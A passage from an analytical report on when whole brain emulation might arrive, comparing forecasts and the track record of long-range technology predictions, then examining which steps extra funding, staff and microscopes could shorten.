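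Sandberg calls the result largely a combination of "the author's own guesses". He wanted a model whose assumptions other people could see and replace, and he tested some replacements himself.

### Changing the computing curve

The main version uses a data set on computing progress that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Earlier versions used one that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. Sandberg also tried a plain exponential curve, which never levels off.

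| | Koh and Magee data, S-curve | Nordhaus data, S-curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| 50 per cent by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| 75 per cent by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | does not happen |
| Arrives last | hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% | neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% | hardware, in most scenarios |

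The Nordhaus version's median is five years earlier than the main version's, but it covers only the 49 per cent of scenarios in which hardware becomes good enough. Across all scenarios, the chance of an emulation is about 37 per cent by 2074, compared with 40 per cent by 2064 in the main version. In the Nordhaus version, the chance never reaches 50 per cent. The two data sets also imply different bottlenecks, which matters to anyone using the model to decide what to fund.

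On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected to the S-curve in response to the Nordhaus version. The curve implies that the cost of computing will soon reach a permanent floor. Hanson accepted that physics sets limits and that progress could slow, but he found it "crazy implausible" that costs would stop falling for good while artificial computing was still far more expensive than a biological brain, which is a long way from optimal. He also pointed out that the money available to a project never grows in the model, which amounts to assuming that economic growth stops.

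Both criticisms are sound. Physical limits on a chip do not determine what a richer society can afford. The $1 billion cap is also low for a forecast that runs past 2100, since the European Commission promised about that much to the Human Brain Project in 2013.

An appendix to the current version of the paper addresses the first criticism but not the second. It replaces the S-curves with an exponential curve, which never levels off, so hardware eventually becomes good enough in every scenario. Removing the pessimistic assumption that progress levels off moves the median 51 years later, to 2115, because the exponential follows the average rate over the whole history of computing, which is slower than the post-2000 rate that the S-curves follow at first. Hanson's objection therefore bears mainly on whether emulation ever becomes affordable. It justifies an earlier date only if computing also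 keeps improving at something like its recent rate.

Hardware will probably be ready before the median date of 2115. On the roadmap's slower trend, $1 million would buy enough computing for an emulation at the electrophysiology level by 2068, and hardware has roughly kept to that trend since 2008. If the newer, lower estimates of the computing a brain needs are also right, hardware would rarely be the last requirement met. The date would then depend mostly on when the research starts and how long the neuroscience takes, the two factors for which Sandberg had the least evidence.

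### A survey of neuroscientists

In the largest survey on the question, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie questioned 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 (*What are memories made of?*, *PLOS ONE*, 2025). They recruited 33 specialists in how brains store memories and 279 people with abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference.

For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that at least one member would have been emulated. A system counted as an emulation only if nobody could tell its behaviour from the original's. The table gives the median answers.

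| Species | 10 per cent confident | 50 per cent confident | 90 per cent confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents could also answer "never", so these dates do not assume that emulation is possible. The median neuroscientist gives human emulation a 10 per cent chance by 2075. The main version of Sandberg's forecast gives it a 40 per cent chance by 2064, even with the hardware failures included.

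The human date is less precise than it looks. Respondents had to choose from a list of years that ran in steps of ten up to 2095 and then jumped to 2125, 2150 and 2200. Someone whose best guess was 2112 or 2135 would have had to round it to 2125.

Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the conference group responded, and 230 people finished the survey. With response rates this low, people with a particular interest in emulation could easily have dominated the sample, though this is less likely because the invitation described only a survey on the neuroscience of memory and offered $75 or $20 for completing it. A bigger limitation is that most respondents have never tried to build an emulation or estimate the cost of one.

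Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked neuroscientists how likely it was that a preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40 per cent if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded the animal's own brain cells. Neuroscientists evidently doubt that structure alone is enough, but the cheaper plans for emulating a mammal depend on predicting activity from structure.

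### Prediction platforms

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from the public into a community estimate. In late 2025, the median forecast for its question *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, from 173 forecasters. Slightly earlier, the median was March 2073 with the same number of forecasters, so the estimate may consist largely of old, unrevised forecasts.

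The Metaculus median is close to Sandberg's, but the middle half of the Metaculus forecast runs from January 2042 to 2207, a span of 165 years, compared with 27 years in Sandberg's main version. A model can only reflect uncertainty about the quantities it includes, while forecasters can also allow for a war, an unexpected discovery or a mistake in the models they have read. A wide range is more reasonable for a technology that nobody has demonstrated even in a worm.

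In a related Metaculus question, *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, forecasters estimate what an hour of running time will cost. In mid-2026 the median from 41 forecasters was $5,306, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from about $90 to $236,000. The price assumes that an emulation exists and excludes the cost of building it. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2073 date. A moderately detailed model would cost about $40,000 an hour on today's chips, and on the roadmap's slower trend that price would fall more than a millionfold by 2073. The two forecasts are consistent only if the first emulation needs far more detail or computing almost stops getting cheaper, and it is more likely that few of the forecasters compared the two questions.

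In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?*, 434 forecasters put the chance at 1 per cent. This estimate is also conditional, because the question becomes void if no human-level digital intelligence, emulated or otherwise, appears before 2060. It is the chance that emulation comes first, not the chance that emulation is achieved at all.

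### Individual forecasters

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) considered whether emulation was plausible by 2063. The two major uncertainties they identified were whether engineers can build tiny probes that collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation becomes cooperative or competitive. They derived four scenarios from these and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation succeeds and people use it fairly cooperatively. This is weaker than a forecast of success, because the probability of the most likely of four scenarios could be only slightly above 25 per cent, and they give no probability in the paper's summary.

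About thirty researchers met near Oxford in May 2023 to discuss whether emulation could arrive much sooner. The summaries in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) show how far apart they were:

- Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, or by 2028. He thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million, about a thousandth of the estimate for a human map at today's prices.
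- Hanson suggested that an age of cheap emulations could begin "in the next century", which could mean either the next hundred years or the years after 2100.
- Randal Koene, of the Carboncopies foundation, which promotes emulation research, spoke about how to shorten the wait. He recommended agreed measures of success, limits on accumulated errors and early tests on simulated brains whose workings researchers already know. The summary of his talk contains no date, so he should not count as a forecaster of any particular year.

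With less than two years left and not even a mouse brain mapped, McIntyre's forecast will almost certainly fail.

An associate professor of psychology at the Georgia Institute of Technology gives a much longer estimate, in an article that circulated in 2025 through Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist*. The professor fully expects uploading to work one day but "would be shocked" if it did so within 100 years, and thinks it might happen in 200. The main reason is that nobody knows how much biological detail a model needs, the same uncertainty that moved the roadmap's dates by decades. The professor reaches a later date by expecting a model to need a lot of detail, and by forecasting uploading rather than a generic emulation.

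### What each date depends on

| Forecast | Predicted result | Date | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole Brain Emulation*, slower trend | A computer able to run a human brain at the electrophysiology level | 2049 with $1 billion, 2068 with $1 million | Computing keeps getting cheaper at the same rate; no allowance for scanning or neuroscience |
| Sandberg, main version | First human emulation | 50% by 2064 | Emulation is possible, hardware becomes good enough and research starts by 2044 |
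| Eth and colleagues | Human emulation with memories and skills intact | Success by 2063 in the likeliest of four scenarios | Suitable probes and a fairly cooperative culture |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | Human emulation whose behaviour nobody can tell from the original's | 50% by about 2125 | None; "never" was an allowed answer |
| Metaculus | First full human emulation | Median of 2073 | None in the question's title |
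| McIntyre at the Foresight workshop | Upload of a human brain | Possibly by 2028 | Very cheap scanning, and success with simpler brains first |
| The Georgia Tech professor | Upload of a particular person | After 2125, perhaps by 2225 | None |
| Schons | First human emulation, probably generic | Late 2040s | An insect or larval-fish emulation succeeds first, with generous funding |

Forecasts without conditions tend to give later dates. This is partly because a forecast that leaves out the failures will always have an earlier median, but there is also real disagreement. Schons expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s if his conditions are met, while the median neuroscientist gives even a worm emulation only a 10 per cent chance by 2035. To give odds that low, neuroscientists would have to think either that funding on the scale Schons assumes is very unlikely, or that it would make much less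 difference than he expects. The survey did not include a question that would distinguish between these two views.

These forecasts are also not fully independent. Sandberg co-wrote the roadmap, took the computing requirements for his 2014 model from it, and co-chaired the 2023 workshop. The roadmap and the model both point to the middle decades of this century, but together they are little more evidence than one forecast would be.

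## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

Forecasts for the first human emulation range from 2028 to after 2125, and it is too early to check them. Many older forecasts about other technologies have reached their predicted dates, and their accuracy gives some idea of how far to trust a date that is decades away. The conclusion depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison.

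### What a track record can show

The simplest measure of a forecasting record is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true. A record can also show whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late. If someone's dates are always five years too early, readers can add five years. Calibration compares stated probabilities with results. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time.

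In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Hardly any of the forecasters had stated a probability, so nobody can check their calibration, that is, whether events they called 90 per cent likely happened about 90 per cent of the time.

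Many of the forecasts were also too vague to score. One from 1964 put the introduction of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but gave no accuracy threshold for "reliable". By contrast, anyone can check a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. Forecast dates for a "convincing" brain emulation are also too vague to score, because they come with no standard for "convincing".

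A high hit rate can come from easy questions. Muehlhauser's example is a prediction that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. To account for how hard the questions were, a study would have to compare its forecasters with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend in a straight line, and few studies make that comparison possible.

People also remember forecasts selectively. In 2014 the press praised the predictions Isaac Asimov made in 1964 about life fifty years later, but Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, knew of nobody who had measured their accuracy. One remedy is to publish a full list of predictions in advance and keep scoring it. Brooks (2019), in *Predictions Scorecard*, does this for predictions he made in 2018 about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050.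 He leaves the original text unedited, but he scores the predictions himself, and Open Philanthropy lists self-scoring among the possible sources of bias in its own staff's forecasting record.

The most careful research on calibration covers much shorter periods. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's best-known forecasting tournaments, most questions were about events one to six months away. In his earlier study of political experts, "long-term" usually meant three to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance over that time, though by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

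### Forecasts for ten to thirty years ahead

In a 2013 study of technology forecasts, Fye, Mullins and two colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time span from the predicted year. A forecast made 20 years ahead could be up to six years early or late and still count as successful. About 38 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of those for eleven years or more.

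Muehlhauser then commissioned a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which set out to check at least 400 long-term forecasts and test whether accuracy varied with method, time frame or subject. Muehlhauser also found its results hard to learn from, and he was unconvinced by the models of random guessing that both studies used for comparison.

Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher figure. From works published in the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer, they collected 81 forecasts of what military technology would be like in 2020. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. They repeated the figure for a NATO audience in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*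 (Kott and Perconti, 2025).

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti gave a forecast full marks if a tested system existed anywhere by 2020, however early it had appeared and whether or not any army used it. They left out forecasts too vague to assess, and did not count technologies that arrived unpredicted. They also deleted qualifiers, so "possible, if research goes well" became a plain prediction. Their list includes contradictory forecasts; one author expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft and another expected none on any ground or air vehicle.

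Kott and Perconti put the success rate at 89 per cent on a looser measure, which counts a forecast as successful if it pointed to a line of research that has since advanced and still attracts investment. Henry Markram's 2009 claim that a human brain could be built in ten years would pass that test, although nobody has built one.

Their comparison between types of technology is more useful. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. A gap that large would arise by chance between 0.4 and 3.5 per cent of the time, depending on how they treated half-right forecasts. Albright (2002) had already found the same pattern in predictions for the year 2000 from a 1967 book by the futurologists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Open Philanthropy (2017) considers the book's list of 100 technologies perhaps its easiest part to evaluate.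 The list was about 80 per cent correct on computers and communication and less than 50 per cent correct in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to forecasters having a trend to extend, because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

### Predictions about AI

The best-known collection of AI forecasts comes from Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They started with 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

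Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts such as journalists and writers. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern, although most came from before the 1990s. If forecasters had relied on evidence about the remaining work, the predicted wait should have shortened over the decades. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

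Schons predicts a human emulation in the late 2040s, 20 to 23 years after he made the forecast, which puts it in the same popular range. The date could still be right, and Schons gives more reasoning than most of the people in the collection, but forecasters tend to give dates about twenty years away whether or not they have good evidence.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a reanalysis of the same data, found that people who predicted AI in public statements gave earlier dates than survey respondents with similar backgrounds. A similar difference may explain part of the gap between Schons's estimate of the late 2040s and the surveyed neuroscientists' median of 2125.

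Records like this one make forecasters look too optimistic, because until a technology arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proved wrong. A prediction of human-level AI for 2150, for example, could not have been proved wrong by 2012. Brain emulation has not arrived either, so every target that has failed so far was too early.

Recent evidence points to the opposite error. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two large surveys of AI researchers, held a year apart. Between them, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. This shift doesn't prove the new date right,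 and Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge anyone's calibration. But it does show that an expert consensus can be too cautious, so the neuroscientists' date of 2125 could be decades late. The comparison with AI is looser for work on living animals, because developers can test and improve software quickly.

### Two sets of marks for Kurzweil

How accurate Ray Kurzweil's forecasts appear depends heavily on who marks them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made detailed predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he marked 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 127, or 86 per cent, correct or essentially correct.

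Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh later used the book as one of five case studies of famous AI predictions, and concluded from them that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. Armstrong also recruited volunteers to mark the book's predictions for 2009 independently, and they judged a little over 40 per cent true or weakly true, about half of Kurzweil's own score. When he repeated the exercise for 2019, the share fell to about a quarter, and volunteers judged more than half of the predictions simply false.

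Some of the disagreement comes from wording. If a prediction says a device will be common, a generous marker may accept that shops sell it, while a strict one requires most people to use it. The fall in accuracy between the predictions for 2009 and those for 2019 is harder to explain this way, and it fits the other evidence that forecasts are less accurate over longer periods. These scores are hard to apply to Kurzweil's prediction of uploading in the early 2040s, because many of his predictions concerned computers and consumer electronics, where he could extend a trend, while uploading also depends on unsolved problems in biology.

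### Error bars on a cost trend

Where a long cost trend exists, forecasters can do more than extend the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a technology's cost is likely to stray from its trend. They treat the logarithm of the cost, *y*, as a random walk that drifts downwards:

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + noise

Here *μ* is the average yearly change and *K* is the typical size of the noise. A bad year pushes the cost up, and later years start from the new level instead of returning to the old line, so errors accumulate. If someone estimates *μ* from *m* years of changes and forecasts *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly:

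*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term in the brackets comes from accumulated noise. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from uncertainty about the slope and shrinks as the historical record gets longer. In practice, good and bad years tend to come in runs, which makes squared errors about twice as large as this formula gives.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, solar panels and DNA sequencing. They made more than 6,000 forecasts from different points in the past, each using only data from the preceding few years and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the method predicted. For solar panels, which had been getting about 10 per cent cheaper each year, they calculated a 5 per cent chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

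The same method can put error bars on the cost of mapping neurons. That cost fell 165-fold in about 38 years, from the worm to the larval zebrafish, or roughly 13 per cent a year. The first and last figures are enough to estimate the slope. There is no yearly series from which to estimate the noise, but Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are also noisier. Their fitted line gives a noise level, *K*, of about 0.12 for this rate of improvement.

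With those inputs, and an allowance for good and bad years coming in runs, the cost would fall about 15-fold over the next 20 years, with a 95 per cent range from about 2.4-fold to 90-fold. If a human emulation costs $30 billion and half of that pays for the map, the chance that the map becomes cheap enough depends on its price today:

| Price of a human map today | Fall needed to reach $15 billion | Chance within 20 years |
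|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 7-fold | about 80% |
| $480 billion | 32-fold | about 20% |
| $720 billion | 48-fold | about 10% |

These chances are probably too high. Farmer and Lafond admit their method works best when the unit of cost stays the same, and the fall in cost from worm to zebrafish partly reflects differences between the animals and the sizes of the projects. They also excluded 13 technologies whose costs showed no clear downward trend. One was nuclear power, which became more expensive. For decades, experts' forecasts of its cost in the US were too low by a factor of about three.

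DNA sequencing offers a much more hopeful comparison. Its cost fell by an average of 57 per cent a year over 13 years of data, and at that rate a sevenfold drop would take a little over two years. But its cost also varied more around the trend than that of any other technology in the collection. In a typical year, it was more than double or less than half the trend value. Nobody has yet shown that brain mapping can improve that fast for a decade.

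Some forecasters prefer a learning curve, which ties cost to the number of units produced instead of the passage of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, so one provides only a limited independent check on the other. Too few connectomes exist to fit a learning curve anyway.

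Imaging suits trend extrapolation because it has a price in every year and improves through many small advances in microscopes, staining and storage. Nobody can say how much biologists understood in 2010, or understand now, of the rules by which synapses change over weeks. Forecasters therefore cannot extrapolate a trend in that understanding or use past deviations from it to calculate a margin of error.

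### Cost overruns in large projects

Even when engineers know how to build something, they usually underestimate its price. The Danish researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected results for more than 16,000 large projects. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and Dan Gardner report that 8.5 per cent met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5 per cent also delivered the promised benefits. Average overruns, after inflation, vary widely:

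| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Rail | 39% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |

A $30 billion emulation would cost about $52 billion if it overran its budget by the average for information technology projects, and $66 billion if it overran by the average for nuclear power projects. But 18 per cent of information technology projects ran more than 50 per cent over budget, and their average overrun was 447 per cent. An overrun of that size would bring the emulation to about $164 billion. Schons allows for an even larger overrun, of tenfold.

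He has good reason to be that cautious. Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the decision to build, when planners have a detailed design, and nobody has one for a human emulation. Dams and railways also use proven methods, which human emulation doesn't have yet. The imaging could overrun less than the rest of the project because it would use thousands of identical microscopes. Flyvbjerg attributes solar power's small overruns to similar repetition, since builders learn from each panel they install.

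### A human emulation by the late 2040s

Schons's forecast looks very different depending on which of these records one compares it with.

| Reference class | Record | What it implies for the late 2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Technology forecasts for 11 or more years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | 14% came true near the predicted year | About a one in seven chance, counting any date from 2041 to 2055 |
| Military sensing and computing (Kott and Perconti) | 0.87 out of 1 | Very likely |
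| Weapons, armour and vehicles (Kott and Perconti) | 0.65 out of 1 | More likely than not |
| Expert dates for human-level AI (Armstrong and Sotala) | All 15 that had come due by 2012 had failed | Little reason to trust the date |
| Mapping cost (Farmer and Lafond's method) | Fell about 13% a year | A 10–80% chance of an affordable map, which is only part of the work |
| Large projects (Flyvbjerg) | 8.5% on time and on budget | Late and over budget, even if it succeeds |
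| Earlier targets for a working emulation | None met | Very unlikely |

Someone who wants to defend or dismiss the forecast can find a row in the table to support either view. The high scores for military sensing and computing are a poor match, because emulation needs more than a computer able to run it. The failed emulation targets are the closest match in subject, but they are few, and most came before today's methods for mapping and recording. The figure from Fye and colleagues is the most reasonable starting point for the forecast as a whole, since it covers many technologies and counts a forecast as correct only if its date was roughly right. If there is an even chance of meeting Schons's condition, that an insect or larval fish is emulated first, that figure halves to one in fourteen.

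A forecast is better split into parts, each with its own reference class. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which can be done with enough work and money, and insight, which needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. Even video games, which involve a lot of creative work, usually come out reasonably close to their announced dates. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture.

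In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala thought brain emulation was one of the few routes to AI for which forecasters had made a convincing case that the remaining work was laborious but needed no new insights. That still seems right for imaging, and increasingly for tracing neurons. It is less convincing for the neuroscience, where basic questions about learning and brain chemistry are still open.

For that part of the work, Sandberg warned that "the reference class will become apparent too late to be useful". Researchers can't look up how long similar problems took until they know what kind of problem they are facing, and they will learn that mainly by solving it. He thought breaking the neuroscience into smaller questions might remove some of the uncertainty.

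An insect or larval-fish emulation would probably provide the first real evidence. If a model with simple neurons and a few fitted constants passed demanding tests, the remaining neuroscience would look more like engineering, and forecasters could use the record of engineering projects. If it failed for reasons nobody understood, forecasters would do better to compare the problem with open scientific questions, which have no typical duration. On Schons's schedule, the result would arrive between 2029 and 2034, little more than a decade before the date for human emulation that it is supposed to support.

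## Which steps a larger budget can shorten

An insect-sized emulation would show how hard the remaining neuroscience is, but somebody has to pay for it first. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, any funder who enters the field now can have an "outsized impact". For that impact to include an earlier human emulation, four things have to be true:

- The main obstacle is missing data.
- Money can buy the data.
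- Researchers know which data they need.
- The supply of trained people and instruments can grow with the budget.

If any of these is false, some of the extra money will pay for work that wasn't holding the project up.

### Is missing data the main obstacle?

The worm C. elegans provides the best evidence that something other than computing power is holding back brain emulation. Nobody has emulated it, although it has only about 300 neurons and Schons estimates that one computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

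More data also improves models. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, among neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms, the type that improved most steadily cut its prediction error by a factor of 1.57 with each doubling of the data. Extending a reliable forecast from about 14 seconds of brain activity to two minutes would take roughly 30 times as much data, or 8,400 worms. At 16 minutes per worm, the length of a typical recent session, that is 2,240 hours of recording. One microscope could do this in a little over a year of normal working hours, and ten could do it in six weeks, so the cost of the instruments is not a serious barrier for an animal this small.

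However, more recordings of the same kind don't always help. When a team tried to predict a larval zebrafish's brain activity, first training the model on two other fish did not improve its predictions. Zanichelli and colleagues reply that one failed attempt on a new test is weak evidence. They also want more data from stimulation experiments. A 2023 proposal would run such experiments on every neuron in the worm, which would take thousands of hours, but its backers have not published a budget.

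Missing data is therefore a good explanation for why no one has emulated a worm. It is a less complete explanation for mammals, because researchers disagree about which data is missing.

### Can money buy the data?

A larger budget can speed up the collection of wiring data. The brain tissue is chemically fixed rather than kept alive, so a laboratory can cut it into blocks, divide them among as many microscopes as it can afford, and image them without a deadline.

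Recording from a living brain is much harder to speed up. According to Asterisk, light can reach about 750 microns (three-quarters of a millimetre) into brain tissue, which is enough for a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fly, but not for a mouse. A second microscope doesn't make the light go deeper, and recording half the brain in each of two mice isn't the same as recording one whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues name recording 100 million neurons as a goal for the next decade, a hundred times the present record, but warn that physical limits may eventually cap the number.

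If researchers can predict a mammal's brain activity from its wiring and molecules instead of measuring it directly, a larger budget can provide the activity data indirectly, by paying to map the wiring and molecules. Finding out whether such predictions work will itself take research.

Researchers may also be able to replace some of the laboratory work on learning with simulation, at much greater expense. Instead of growing a neuron and stimulating it, they could simulate a small part of one, molecule by molecule. The idea comes from a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which also gave the earlier estimate of $30–100 for each measurement of how a neuron changes. With current methods, a simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much, or $30,000 to $1 million, so a million of them would cost $30 billion to $1 trillion.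 Each would probably be more informative than a laboratory measurement, so researchers might need fewer, but laboratory work is currently much cheaper.

### Do researchers know which data to collect?

This is the weakest of the four premises. Researchers broadly agree that three things matter: the electrical activity of single neurons, the wiring, and molecular labels that distinguish types of cell and synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues list many others that might, including hormones, direct electrical connections between neurons, and glia (brain cells that are not neurons). They call the choice among these "a strictly empirical question".

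Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, and nobody knows how much of this variation a model has to reproduce.

For learning, the memo draws on medical evidence. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment signalling tolerates errors. By contrast, changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think, and lack of sleep badly impairs memory. The memo concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might stay coherent but drift away from the original person, much as long-term drug use can change someone. This evidence is reasonable but indirect. Many drugs that affect memory also change moment-to-moment signalling, so they don't show whether learning or signalling needs more detail.

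A wrong guess about which molecules to label could be expensive, because scanning destroys the brain and a team that left out an important label would have to start again with another one. Labelling more molecules would make the scan longer. Expansion microscopy can show four to six kinds of molecule each time the tissue is imaged, and up to about 20 with repeated staining. Twenty labels would take four or five passes, which would raise the 16,000 microscope-years for an optimised human scan to between 64,000 and 80,000. If an emulation needed 100 labels, which is more than current staining methods can handle, the scan would take at least 270,000 microscope-years.

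Money can help to establish which details a brain emulation needs. A well-funded team could collect every kind of data from an insect or a larval fish, build the fullest model it could, and then remove one component at a time to see which removals made the predictions worse. This is the best argument for spending money early, but it would be wise to wait for the results before spending much more on a mammal.

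### Can the field grow with its budget?

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is probably below 5,000 even counting people in related areas of neuroscience, hardware and software.

According to the memo, scanning a human brain in one year would take 1,000 to 2,000 full-time laboratory workers. Including the people who build the microscopes, the total would be 1,500 to 4,000, about the workforce of one large factory. Scanning it in three months would take four times as many laboratory workers, or 4,000 to 8,000.

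Most of the workers would not have to be emulation researchers. Technicians could learn to embed and stain tissue, and robots could do some of the work. The microscopes are fairly simple, and according to the memo, the supply of components would probably be a bigger problem than assembly. But manufacturers make perhaps a few hundred suitable microscopes a year, so an order for 16,000 would require new production lines.

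Experienced scientists are harder to find. Schons points out that the field relies on practical skills that take years or decades to learn in the laboratory. Suppose each experienced researcher can train one newcomer every two years. Starting from 500, the field would have 1,000 people after two years and 4,000 after six. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a sudden increase in funding takes time to have an effect. At $200,000 per person, employing the initial 500 would cost $100 million a year. If the budget were $1 billion a year, there would at first be too few experienced people to spend most of it.

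Some stages can also expand faster than others. Wellcome expects that only a handful of centres worldwide would image a whole mouse brain, while many more groups could share the later software work.

Zanichelli and colleagues also recommend focused research organisations, which bring scientists and engineers together for one large technical project, such as building a data set or a tool, that would be difficult for a university laboratory. E11 Bio is one example. The early worm projects helped to inspire the idea, but nobody has yet set up such an organisation for the worm. In 2021 Stephen Larson of OpenWorm called for something similar, an "Allen Institute for *C. elegans* research".

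*Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, published in The Transmitter, proposes a much larger effort, a new institution with at least $1 billion at its launch. The institution would spend perhaps $100 million each on developing whole-brain recording, molecular maps and emulation. Donors and spin-off companies would provide the money.

Organisations like these could offer engineers steady jobs and make them responsible for a finished product. But in their first years they would recruit from the same few hundred people as everyone else, so they would make better use of the field's existing experts before they added new ones.

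### Dividing the work among more machines

A simple formula shows how much time extra equipment can save. Let *S* be the years of serial steps, meaning work that has to wait for an earlier result. Let *W* be the work that machines can share, in microscope-years, and *M* the number of microscopes. The total time is:

*T* = *S* + *W* ÷ *M*

For an optimised human scan, *W* is 16,000 microscope-years, a figure that relies on faster expansion microscopy than anyone has yet achieved. The scan would take one year with 16,000 microscopes, or three months with 64,000.

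The table adds the serial steps. Nobody knows how long they would take for a human emulation, so the values of 1, 10 and 30 years are only illustrations.

| Microscopes | Scanning time | Total with 1 serial year | Total with 10 serial years | Total with 30 serial years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 10 years | 11 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 16,000 | 1 year | 2 years | 11 years | 31 years |
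| 160,000 | 5 weeks | 1.1 years | 10.1 years | 30.1 years |

If a project needs ten years of scanning and ten years of serial work that extra microscopes can't shorten, using ten times as many microscopes cuts the total from 20 years to 11. Another tenfold increase saves less than one more year, because only one year of scanning is left.

The cost of each year saved rises steeply as a project buys more microscopes. If a microscope costs $250,000 and lasts four years, keeping 1,600 running for ten years means buying about 4,000, for $1 billion. Buying 16,000 would cost $4 billion and finish the same work in one year, so the extra $3 billion saves nine years at about $330 million each. Buying 160,000 would cost $40 billion and finish in 0.1 years. That extra $36 billion saves 0.9 years, which is $40 billion per year saved, or 120 times as much. A project could recover some of this by selling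 or reusing the machines, but the cost per year saved would still rise steeply.

Money can also reduce *W* by paying for better methods. Developing the faster microscopes assumed in the 16,000 figure would save as much scanning time as buying 56 times as many of the present ones, and would almost certainly cost far less. In a discussion under *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the post's writer accepted that existing mapping methods would not scale to whole primate brains without "insane investment of resources", and put more hope in barcoding neurons. But developing a new method is itself a serial step, and nobody can be sure how long it will take.

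### Steps that have to wait

The memo gives rough time estimates for most of the serial steps. The estimates assume that AI systems far more capable than today's do all the planning, programming and proofreading, so they are closer to minimum times than to a realistic schedule for human researchers.

| Step | Estimated time | What more money could do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tissue chemically | Several weeks | Treat more tissue at once, but no faster |
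| Growing neurons to study how they change | 1–3 months per batch; 3–12 months for two to four batches | Pay for larger batches, but not faster growth |
| Scanning a mouse brain, emulating it and checking the result | 2–4 months, with weeks or months for each further attempt | Run several trials at once |
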